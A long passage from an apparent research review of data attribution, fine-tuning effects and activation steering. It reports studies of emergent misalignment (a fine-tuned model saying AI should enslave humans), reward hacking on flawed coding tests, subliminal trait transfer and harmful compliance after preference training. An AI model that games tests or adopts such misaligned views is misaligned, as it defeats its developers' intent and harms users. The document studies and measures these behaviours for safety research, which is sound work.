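The estimate can be well off even for a model with a single weight, *θ*. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each number *z* is half the squared distance, ½(*θ* − *z*)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, *θ*\* = 3. At that point, the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so the optimum shifts by 3 per unit of *ε*. Removing the 6 means setting *ε* = −1/3, which should lower the optimum by 1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5, so the estimate is off by 0.5.

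The estimate is too small because the formula keeps the curvature of all three examples. Removing the 6 removes its upward pull on the optimum, but also a third of the curvature, which limits how far the optimum moves. In this example the true shift is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the estimate, a factor of 1.5 for three examples and about 1.001 for a thousand. The error grows with the share of the dataset removed, and the factor is 1.25 when researchers remove a fifth of it.

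Curvature in *M* causes a further error. Suppose the test loss is ½(*θ* − 2)², which is 0.5 at *θ* = 3. The influence function predicts that removing the 6 will lower the loss by 1, to −0.5, but this loss can't be negative. Retraining without the 6 gives a loss of 0.125. In a neural network, the Hessian also changes as the weights move, so errors are harder to predict.

Koh and Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). For a logistic regression model that classified handwritten digits, the predicted effects of leaving out single examples closely matched the effects of retraining without them. This is a favourable case because such a model has one best solution and each example is a tiny part of the data.

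### Adapting the estimate to large models

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian has an inverse. Both assumptions are usually false for large networks. Training stops before the weights settle, and in many directions the loss is almost flat, so inverting the Hessian means dividing by numbers close to zero. Barez and colleagues report that the original formula performs poorly in practice for these reasons.

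**Damped curvature approximations** replace *H*⁻¹ with (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹, where *G* is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and *λ* > 0 keeps the flat directions from dominating. In the example with three numbers, *λ* = 0.5 would shrink the estimated shift from 1 to 0.67. With damping, the formula estimates how the trained weights would change if *z* counted more in the training loss and a penalty kept both the weights and the model's predictions near their present values, so it no longer describes a model trained from scratch without *z*.

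For a model with a billion weights, *G* would have 10¹⁸ entries. The EK-FAC method makes this manageable by treating each layer separately and approximating its block of *G* with two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, these have 2 million entries instead of a trillion. The method assumes that curvature between layers doesn't matter and that a layer's inputs are roughly independent of the gradients flowing back to it. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They checked their estimates against the damped quantity, which tests the numerical approximation but not whether removing the data would have the predicted effect.

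**Methods that follow training checkpoints** don't need a Hessian. One training step on *z* moves the weights against the gradient of *z*, so it lowers the test loss if the gradients of *z* and of the test loss point in similar directions. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up this agreement over saved checkpoints *t*, each multiplied by its learning rate *η*ₜ:

score(*z*) = Σₜ *η*ₜ · ∇*M*(*θ*ₜ) · ∇*ℓ*(*z*, *θ*ₜ).

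An example can help at one stage of training and harm at another. If the one-weight model starts at *θ* = 0 and the test value is 2, a step towards 6 reduces the test loss at first but increases it at *θ* = 3. TracIn can detect this reversal, but it assumes that each step is small, that a few checkpoints represent all the steps between them, and that an early update doesn't alter the effect of later ones.

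A newer method, MAGIC, drops the last two assumptions by differentiating the final test loss through every update the model actually received. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested it on small language models learning arithmetic. They removed random sets of training text, retrained, and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and observed changes in loss. MAGIC predicted these changes well over short stretches of training, but not over a whole run. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the derivatives grew by at least 0.4% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivatives' size removed the overflow, but the correlation was still only about 0.2. Over four 100-step windows in a model with 152 million weights, the correlation was at least 0.99 in three and at least 0.86 in the fourth.

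**Methods fitted to retrained models** use the same set of retrained models to estimate the influence of many examples. To build a datamodel, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear regression that predicts a test output from which examples each subset included. Each coefficient is the estimated influence of one example. Datamodels are based on actual retraining, but they assume that the effects of examples add up. This assumption fails for the two redundant documents, because including either one has an effect but adding the other has no further effect. *TRAK* (2023) requires less computation because it approximates a trained network as a linear model, compresses its gradients with random projections, and averages over only a few trained models. According to Barez and colleagues, its results are comparable to those of datamodels.

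### Matching text is not the same as finding a cause

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches for a model's words in its training data, covering all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. It finds the longest passages of an answer that occur verbatim in the data, keeps those made up of many or rare tokens, and displays up to ten source documents for each. The search is fast, taking about 4.5 seconds for an average answer, because the tool sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it.

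A match shows that the text was available to the model during training, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. The model may have learned what a common phrase says from thousands of other pages that word it differently. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

Verbatim search also misses sources whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code breaks the match into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to answers about moral dilemmas, 86% of the matched text was in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. Part of this difference may arise because the reasoning is longer, but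 the matches still do little to explain why the model decided as it did.

Influence functions can pick out training examples that share no wording with the prompt. Barez and colleagues show this with a request to translate a passage about a dog and a frisbee into Chinese, for which one influential training text pairs English and Chinese sentences about celebrities. Such text plausibly taught the model to translate, but only retraining the model without it would test this.

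### Removing the data and retraining

Most tests of attribution for safety-relevant behaviour use fine-tuning, because it takes little enough compute to repeat. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, then asked it 44 questions on other topics. Another language model judged about 45% of the answers misaligned.

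They scored each training example with an influence function, using a measure of misalignment as *M*. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained. They did this 12 times for each condition, with different seeds and data orders, to average out random variation.

| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | Almost unchanged |
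| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a safety classifier | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to the classifier | About 47% |

Removing examples at random made almost no difference, so the changes must come from which examples the researchers removed, not how many. The scores also ranked examples across the whole range. Training on the most influential tenth of the data raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points compared with training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20 points.

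But removing the most influential fifth of the examples prevented only a small part of the misalignment, and a model trained only on low-influence examples still became misaligned. That model also gave less bad advice on the original topic, so the scores may partly reflect how well an example teaches the narrow task. Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made examples influential. The scores correlated only moderately with ratings of how wrong or overconfident the advice was, and selecting examples by those ratings had a smaller effect.

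Xiao and Aranguri (*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, 2026) traced a fault that nobody had planted. After preference training, which uses pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests if they included a harmless formatting instruction. For each of the 378,341 pairs, they took the average activation on the accepted answer and subtracted the average on the rejected one. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction associated with the fault, removed the top-ranked pairs, and repeated the preference training. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, which was 7.63% with all the data.

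| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 |
| Activation differences | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |
| Language model rating toxicity | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 |

The best method depends on how much data is removed. The study's error margins cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs, and the random removals differ by 1.5 points, so small gaps between methods may be noise. The drop from 7.63% to 2.86% is too large to dismiss as noise. Ranking the pairs by activations cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the language model.

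Here the attribution did suggest an explanation, because many of the top-ranked pairs had their labels the wrong way round, with the harmful answer accepted and the refusal rejected. When Xiao and Aranguri switched the labels of the top 30,000 pairs instead of removing them, harmful answers fell to 1.66%. Switching 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96%, so only part of the improvement came from targeting the top-ranked pairs. The model also scored about four points lower on a mathematics test, whichever pairs they switched.

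### Do the same examples matter in another run?

An attribution that is correct for one training run can be wrong for another. In the arithmetic experiments, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and found rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. In the career-advice work and related datasets, scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. The fine-tuned models all started from the same pretrained weights, which probably explains much of the difference, though the two teams also used different scoring methods. Scores from a different model agreed less and were generally less effective for choosing which examples to remove.

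Broad categories of data were more consistent. Across the arithmetic runs, worked examples and simple sums were two to three times as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks as in the data overall. Their average score was near zero because the positive and negative effects nearly cancelled. When the researchers removed all worked examples from a later part of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of random data. The worked examples shared the test's format, so the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic. Either way, adding up small individual effects would not have shown how much the model depended on the whole category.

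### The origin of a mechanism and its present operation

A circuit describes how a model produces a behaviour, while attribution traces the behaviour to training data. Ablating the circuit can stop the behaviour in an existing model, but it doesn't identify the responsible data, and training the next model on the same data may produce the circuit again. Removing that data before training can prevent this, but it doesn't change a model that has already learned from it or show which components to alter.

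*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) connects the two by attributing an internal direction to training data. It replaces *M* in the influence formula with the strength of a chosen direction in the model's activations, such as one associated with malicious answers. This helps when a single test answer contains incidental details. For one malicious answer, ordinary influence functions ranked training data about legal terms and tax relief highly, while the new method ranked data about criminality and conspiracy theories highly. In retraining tests on four datasets, removing the new method's top-ranked examples reduced malicious behaviour more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. A shortcut that only measures how far each example's activations lie along the direction was about 20 times faster, but sometimes failed when the training data were unlike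 the test questions.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) links training pairs to an interpretable description of how a model's features determine its decisions. Some pairs mainly affected features they were not meant to change, and retraining without them improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's distinctive value to developers is explanation, because the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the ones it should see next.

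## Can the effects of fine-tuning be explained, and predicted in advance?

Researchers can explain some effects of fine-tuning, and in a few experiments they have predicted, before training, which way a model's behaviour would change. They are much worse at predicting how large the change will be. Most of the evidence comes from small datasets that researchers built to produce one particular fault.

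Fine-tuning can change behaviour that is not mentioned in the training data, so reading a dataset may not help a developer decide whether to use it.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the best-known example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were about 6% of its answers to a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never answered this way.

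In two control experiments, fine-tuning did not have this effect. One used secure code, and the other used the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide a flaw from its user.

### The persona explanation

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, and searched for features that became more active after fine-tuning. The researchers then steered the model by adding or subtracting these features' directions in activation space.

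The most influential feature, a "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in misaligned models made such answers rarer. Its activity also helped distinguish misaligned models from others. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore alignment.

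On this account, the model learned to represent such characters during pretraining, and the narrow dataset made one of these representations active everywhere. The steering experiments are good evidence that the feature affects the finished model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning changed the behaviour through this feature, because other internal changes could have contributed. A researcher can test this more directly by interfering with the feature during training.

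### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They studied traits such as malice, sycophancy and the tendency to make up facts in two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to such a trait, and they find it as follows:

1. They name and describe a trait. Another language model writes pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for the trait and one asking the model to avoid it, along with questions likely to reveal it.
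2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. A judge model checks the answers, and the researchers discard those that did not follow the instruction.
3. They average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer, and then over all the answers of each kind.
4. They subtract one average from the other:

*v* = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it).

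The distance a model moved along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly it showed the corresponding trait afterwards. Measuring this distance requires the fine-tuned model, so it can explain a change in behaviour only after fine-tuning.

For a forecast, the researchers use only the original model and the dataset. They take each answer in the dataset and the answer the original model would have given to the same prompt, and compare the two along the vector:

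projection difference = average of (*h*(dataset answer) − *h*(model's own answer)) · *v̂*,

where *h* is the average activation over an answer and *v̂* is the persona vector scaled to length 1. Suppose the dataset's answers have an average projection of 3.5 and the model's own answers 2.0. The difference of 1.5 means that the data would pull the model towards the trait. Subtracting the model's own answers matters because a prompt about a villain may raise both values without teaching the model anything new.

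The projection difference was a good predictor of which datasets would strengthen a trait. However, Chen and colleagues had built many of these datasets to contain different amounts of a fault, and datasets that differ so widely are easier to rank than several that all look acceptable.

**Preventative steering** adds the persona vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, then stops when training ends. If the vector already shifts the activations the way fine-tuning on the data would, the weights need to change less to produce that shift. The finished model shows less of the trait than it would have without steering. This result supports the view that fine-tuning changes the trait partly by shifting activations along the vector's direction, though adding a large enough vector might also reduce the trait by disrupting learning in general.

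Preventative steering caused a fairly small loss of general ability. It lowered scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions, less than subtracting the vector from the finished model did. Steering at a single layer did not always stop the trait from developing, but steering at several layers worked better. Developers also have to know in advance which trait to block, and those training a model on insecure code would have little reason to expect it to talk about enslaving people.

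### Simulating fine-tuning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict the effects of a dataset without a persona vector. They run the untouched model on each of the *n* examples and average the activations at the last token, separately for each layer *l*:

*h*_data^(*l*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *h*ᵢ^(*l*).

They then ask the same untouched model a set of test questions, adding this average to its activations *a*^(*l*) at every layer:

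*ã*^(*l*) = *a*^(*l*) + *α* · *h*_data^(*l*).

The number *α* sets the strength of the addition. The prediction is the share of answers that show the behaviour in question. Making the prediction takes between a tenth and about a quarter of the GPU time that fine-tuning takes.

For the main test, they assembled datasets that make a model favour a target animal, place or politician. People and language models had screened out examples with any apparent connection to the target. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, an open model, named the target when asked for its favourite.

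| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on a neutral dataset also made the model almost stop naming New York (0.8% of the time), so the simulation seems to have missed a general effect of fine-tuning rather than an effect of this dataset. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, named pandas 63.4% of the time after fine-tuning, against a prediction of 23.2%.

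The baselines did worse. A keyword search and a language model that read the data both found nothing, and adding random vectors produced rates below 2%. These results are a reason to look at activations when the text looks harmless.

They also tested whether fine-tuning on harmless instructions or on code would make the model comply with more harmful requests. The rate started at 40.75% and rose in all four cases, as predicted. But the predictions were off by 4.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change. Insecure code raised the rate slightly less than secure code did (to 45.4%, against 47.9%). This experiment therefore did not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues found, though it measured compliance with harmful requests instead of misaligned opinions.

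The choice of *α* is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and took the best result as the prediction. In the Reagan test, with four examples from the dataset, the predicted rate was 15.6% at *α* = 1, 17.6% at *α* = 2, and zero at *α* = 3, where the model began to produce nonsense. A developer who doesn't know the outcome needs a rule for choosing *α*. Until someone fixes such a rule and tests it on new datasets, the close matches are only weak evidence that the method can forecast.

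### Forecasting reward hacking

Much of a chat model's later training uses reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In **reward hacking**, the model scores well without doing what its developers intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) reports an ROC-AUC of 0.82 for predicting reward hacking between one checkpoint and the next in models about the size of GPT-2. A case counted as reward hacking if the learned reward for a prompt rose while the score from an outside judge, a Claude model, fell.

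The inputs were the current reward, the scores of two judges, the length and variety of the answer, how far the model's output probabilities had drifted from those of its starting version, and the reward model's uncertainty. None came from the activations of the model being trained. The uncertainty comes closest to an internal measurement, since Abahana estimated it by switching off random parts of the reward model, but it describes the reward model rather than the model that does the hacking.

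The forecast is also less useful than one might expect from the 0.82. Only 6.6% of the test cases were reward hacking, and one alarm in six was correct. By these figures, the forecast raised about 180 alarms and caught 30 of the 38 hacks. The same prompts could appear in both the fitting and the test data. Regression to the mean may also explain part of the result, because the strongest predictor was a high judge score at the earlier checkpoint. A high score has more room to fall, and a fall in the judge score is half of the definition of a hack.

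In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model with 14 billion weights on problems whose automatic tests had three loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions that used the loopholes and asked it whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other language models scored the answers.

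The model could judge correctness from around step 27, predict what the tests would accept from around step 47, and explain the loopholes from around step 103. Sustained hacking began around step 164. A combined score crossed its threshold about 40 steps earlier, although the researchers chose that threshold to describe these runs. The score also gave information about later hacking that the current hacking rate did not. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of solutions were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 37% if the score was high and 5% if it was low.

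These forecasts rely on the model's written answers to questions. Beigi and colleagues also built directions in activation space for the three abilities, in much the same way as persona vectors. Each ability appeared in the activations 4 to 7 steps before it appeared in the answers. But the researchers computed the directions at step 200, after hacking was well established, so someone monitoring the run at step 22 would have needed directions from an earlier run.

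The directions were more useful for identifying causes. Removing all three lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing control directions did, and barely changed ordinary coding accuracy (0.61 before, 0.59 after). But more solutions failed the tests, so the removal did not turn hacks into honest solutions.

Another experiment shows that a large change in behaviour can hide what has stayed the same. When the researchers replaced the flawed tests with complete ones, hacking fell from 40% of solutions to 3%, but the model's answers about the loopholes hardly changed. After they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps.

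A forecast can be made before the training run without using model internals. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) describe each training prompt by the probabilities that the model will solve it correctly, hack it, or do something else. Their simulator draws outcomes from these probabilities and updates them with rules learned from earlier runs, so a successful hack on one prompt can make hacks on others more likely. Repeating the simulation gives a range of estimates for when hacking begins, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

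They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-weight model and tested it on eight training plans for a 4-billion-weight model. The predicted median onset of hacking was off by 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85. Estimates based on five real runs of the same training plan were less accurate for further runs, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. They then used the simulator to find an order of training problems that delayed hacking by 96.6%.

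The forecasts cover only hacks that a detector already recognises, and the new runs drew on the same set of coding problems. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reports another output-based method, which estimates how readily a model would produce each type of exploit. The trend in these estimates perfectly separated the types that later emerged from those that did not. The group cautions that its prediction task may not be realistic and that the method still needs testing in reinforcement learning. Even so, these results set a baseline for activation-based forecasts, and no one has yet shown that adding activations to a simulator such as SimHack would improve it.

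### Comparing a model before and after training

**Model diffing** compares a model's internals before and after further training. The OpenAI researchers' search for features that became more active is one form of it.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses a simpler form. It runs both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning data, and averages the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

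*δ*ⱼ = average over texts of (*h*ⱼ after fine-tuning − *h*ⱼ before).

The paper then translates *δ*ⱼ into words by inserting it into a prompt and reading off the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability. It also steers the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of *δ*ⱼ to its activations as it generates text. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the recovered tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model wrote about tripling the risk and doubling one's return.

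To measure how much this reveals, the researchers gave the results to a language model that had to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on and could also question the models. With the activation differences, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as a version that could only ask questions, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

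The traces mostly reveal the subject of the training data. Knowing that a model was trained on stock tips doesn't explain why it became misaligned on other topics. The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting to data in which every example shares a theme. Removing the traces made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as would be expected from overfitting.

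A large internal change is not necessarily an important one. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion weights on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns and representations had changed. They also used attribution patching to find the 400 connections that mattered most for the task, and confirmed with real patches that disrupting these hurt performance much more than disrupting random ones.

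The layers that changed most during fine-tuning were largely not the ones with the most important components, so the cause of a new behaviour may not be where the activations changed most. This doesn't show that the large changes were irrelevant, because the important connections are those the fine-tuned model uses to do the task, and many of them may have done the same work before fine-tuning. To find out which changes produced the improvement, a researcher would have to copy activations between the two versions of the model and see which ones transfer the improvement.

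### Standards for explaining a change

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that researchers should explain the change itself instead of explaining each version of the model and comparing the results. They begin by defining what needs explaining. If *B* is a measure of some behaviour, a behavioural shift occurs when

|*B*(after) − *B*(before)| > *ε*,

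where *ε* is a threshold chosen for the application. In their example, a medical chatbot tells users to seek urgent help in 85% of emergencies. This rises to 90% after fine-tuning and falls to 20% after a change to its instructions. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the fall counts as a shift.

They propose ten requirements, in four groups:

- **Comparability.** Researchers should examine both versions on the same inputs, trace the change to particular components, and separate differences that accompany the new behaviour from those that occur without it.
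- **Validity.** The explanation should survive rewording of the prompts and other small variations. Placebo controls should show that it applies to this intervention and not to training in general.
- **Actionability.** The explanation should lead to hypotheses that researchers can test by intervening, and identify ways to correct the behaviour without much other damage.
- **Monitoring.** Researchers should establish when the change began, link each claim to the data and settings behind it, and state their conclusions clearly and with appropriate confidence.

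The placebo requirement may be the most useful, because any training changes a model's activations somewhere. The secure-code control in *Emergent Misalignment* is a placebo test for behaviour. An equivalent test of the toxic persona feature would check that it stays inactive after equally intensive training on harmless data. Without a neutral dataset for comparison, a reader of *From Data to Behavior* might have attributed a drop to the New York dataset that fine-tuning on neutral data also caused.

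Ciaperoni and colleagues focus on audits and accident reports, which come after the event. Their ten requirements don't include predicting the effects of an untried dataset, so an explanation could satisfy them all and still be of little use to a developer choosing training data.

### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a difficult case for any method that relies on reading the data. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. In the main example, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Misalignment spread in a similar way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

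The effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry no message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues support this with a proof for models that start from the same weights. Let *Δ* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how each output changes with each weight. On any input, the outputs of teacher and student then differ by about *JΔ*. If the student takes one small training step with learning rate *η* to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by about *η JᵀJΔ*. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by *Δ*:

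(*η JᵀJΔ*) · *Δ* = *η* ‖*JΔ*‖² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so the step cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs depend on those weights in a different way and the argument no longer holds. The proof covers only a single small step and doesn't predict how strong the trait will become.

Activations can reveal what a model learned from fine-tuning even when it isn't apparent in the training text, at least after training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* includes a model that learned to love cats from training data containing only number sequences. The tokens recovered from its activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". This success rests on a single case, because the researchers could find no other open model that had reliably acquired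 its intended preference this way.

Before training, the simulation in *From Data to Behavior* detected some hidden preferences that neither keywords nor a language model could find, but it predicted their strength poorly. Both methods also used datasets in which every example carried the signal, and Wang and colleagues expect the task to become harder when biased examples are mixed with normal ones.

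### Ordinary post-training

Developers normally fine-tune a model on large mixtures of tasks, so it's doubtful how far results from narrow datasets apply to ordinary fine-tuning. In the activation-difference experiments, mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the readable traces, though some models then failed to learn what they were supposed to. The researchers warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training, such as chat training. An auditing method that does well on narrowly trained models may be detecting a side effect of how researchers made them.

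The phenomena themselves seem less artificial. Chen and colleagues used the projection difference to rank examples from collections of real conversations, and fine-tuning on the highest-ranked examples strengthened the trait more than fine-tuning on random ones. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned reward hacking in its production training environments became misaligned on unrelated tests. Outsiders can't tell how general this result is because they don't know the details of Anthropic's training, so *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tests whether it can be reproduced with other models.

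In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues collected 213 fine-tuned models published online, mostly for purposes unrelated to safety research. They measured how each model's responses to 1,523 harmful requests differed from those of its base model, then trained a small add-on network that lets a fine-tuned model describe how its own safety has changed. The descriptions remained informative for models and categories of harm left out of the add-on's training, and were generally better when the add-on processed the activation differences caused by fine-tuning separately. This is some evidence that unplanned changes also leave usable traces, but the method needs the fine-tuned model, so it cannot screen a dataset before training.

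Studies of ordinary reinforcement learning find that it changes a model's internals more narrowly than the change in behaviour might suggest. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with 1 billion weights through 13 checkpoints as it learned to solve arithmetic problems. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while probes that detect a planted reasoning error worked about equally well at every checkpoint. A probe could distinguish early from late checkpoints at the final answer (AUC-ROC 0.93), but hardly at all during the reasoning. The researchers conclude that training changed which answers the model gives but not how it represents errors. However, the gain in accuracy was small, and a probe that detects information in a model can miss changes in how the model uses it.

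*Thinking Leakage* (2026) instead estimates how much of the gain from training comes from drift along one direction in activation space. It studies models that can answer with or without a long passage of written reasoning, after training meant to improve their answers without it. The paper treats the drift as the thinking mode leaking into the non-thinking mode. The researchers steered against the drift and measured how much accuracy was lost. If training adds 10 percentage points and the steering removes 6, the drift accounts for 0.6 of the gain. This share ranged from 0.42 to 0.79 where both the drift and the remaining changes had helped. At several other checkpoints, one raised accuracy and the other lowered it, so the share had no clear meaning.

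An earlier training run may be more useful than any internal measurement made so far for predicting what ordinary post-training will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared ways of predicting which problems a new run would help a model solve. The best single predictor was the improvement on each problem at an existing checkpoint from a different family of runs on the same base model. Across pairs of such checkpoints, the median correlation was 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for the other. This predictor beat every measurement of the base model that the researchers tried, as well as the success rate of a larger model. The method needs only a few dozen answers per problem, but someone must already have post-trained the same base model.

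## Does knowing the mechanism make a model easier to steer?

Knowing the mechanism helps somewhat. We can better guess whether a feature will change a model's answer if we know which later features it affects, and we can calculate some effects of steering in advance if a model is built around named concepts. But the measured improvements are modest, and a plain prompt can still do as well.

### What steering changes

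Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while the model generates text:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *h* is the residual stream at some layer, *v* is the direction and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* pushes the model away from the behaviour. Researchers often compute *v* as a difference between average activations, as with persona vectors. They can also take *v* from a sparse autoencoder or transcoder feature.

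A causal prediction about steering would specify, before the run, which behaviour will change, in which direction and by how much, what else will change, and over what range of *α* this holds. For example, a researcher might predict that an *α* between 0.5 and 1 will raise the refusal rate by 20 to 30 percentage points and lower a mathematics score by less than one point, and that the text will become incoherent above 1.5. In practice, researchers often try several values of *α* and report the one that worked best.

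For small *α*, the slope of the output gives a rough forecast, as in attribution patching. If *ℓ*_y is the logit of token *y*, then

change in *ℓ*_y ≈ *α* · (*v* · ∇*ℓ*_y),

where the gradient is taken with respect to *h*. If the slope along *v* is 0.8, an *α* of 0.5 should raise the logit by about 0.4. The forecast gets worse as *α* grows because later layers are nonlinear. In particular, most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each component reads it. When *αv* is much longer than *h*, the rescaled sum is almost entirely *v*, and little information about the text remains. This is one reason why strong steering tends to produce nonsense.

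### Features that detect without controlling

A feature that earlier layers activate whenever a topic comes up can still have no effect on the answer, because its effect depends on which later components use it.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary research notes from May, describes two transcoder features that respond to the word "green" when a user asks for the colour of grass. Both promote green-related tokens. Suppressing the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second has no effect. The first is connected to later features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The second is connected to features for hex codes, which programmers use to specify colours. This suggested that the second feature should matter when the question is about codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing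 the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

They then tested whether downstream connections help to predict which features steer. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different information about them. The score is

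(rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1),

so 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

To choose which downstream features to show, the researchers weighted each connection by how the two features are active together on real text. With only the activating text, the standard way to describe a feature, the ranking was barely better than guessing. Downstream features helped more than the promoted tokens did, but even the best score is far from 0. Ten groups is also a small sample, and the model only had to find the one effective feature in each, whereas an auditor would not know whether a group contained one.

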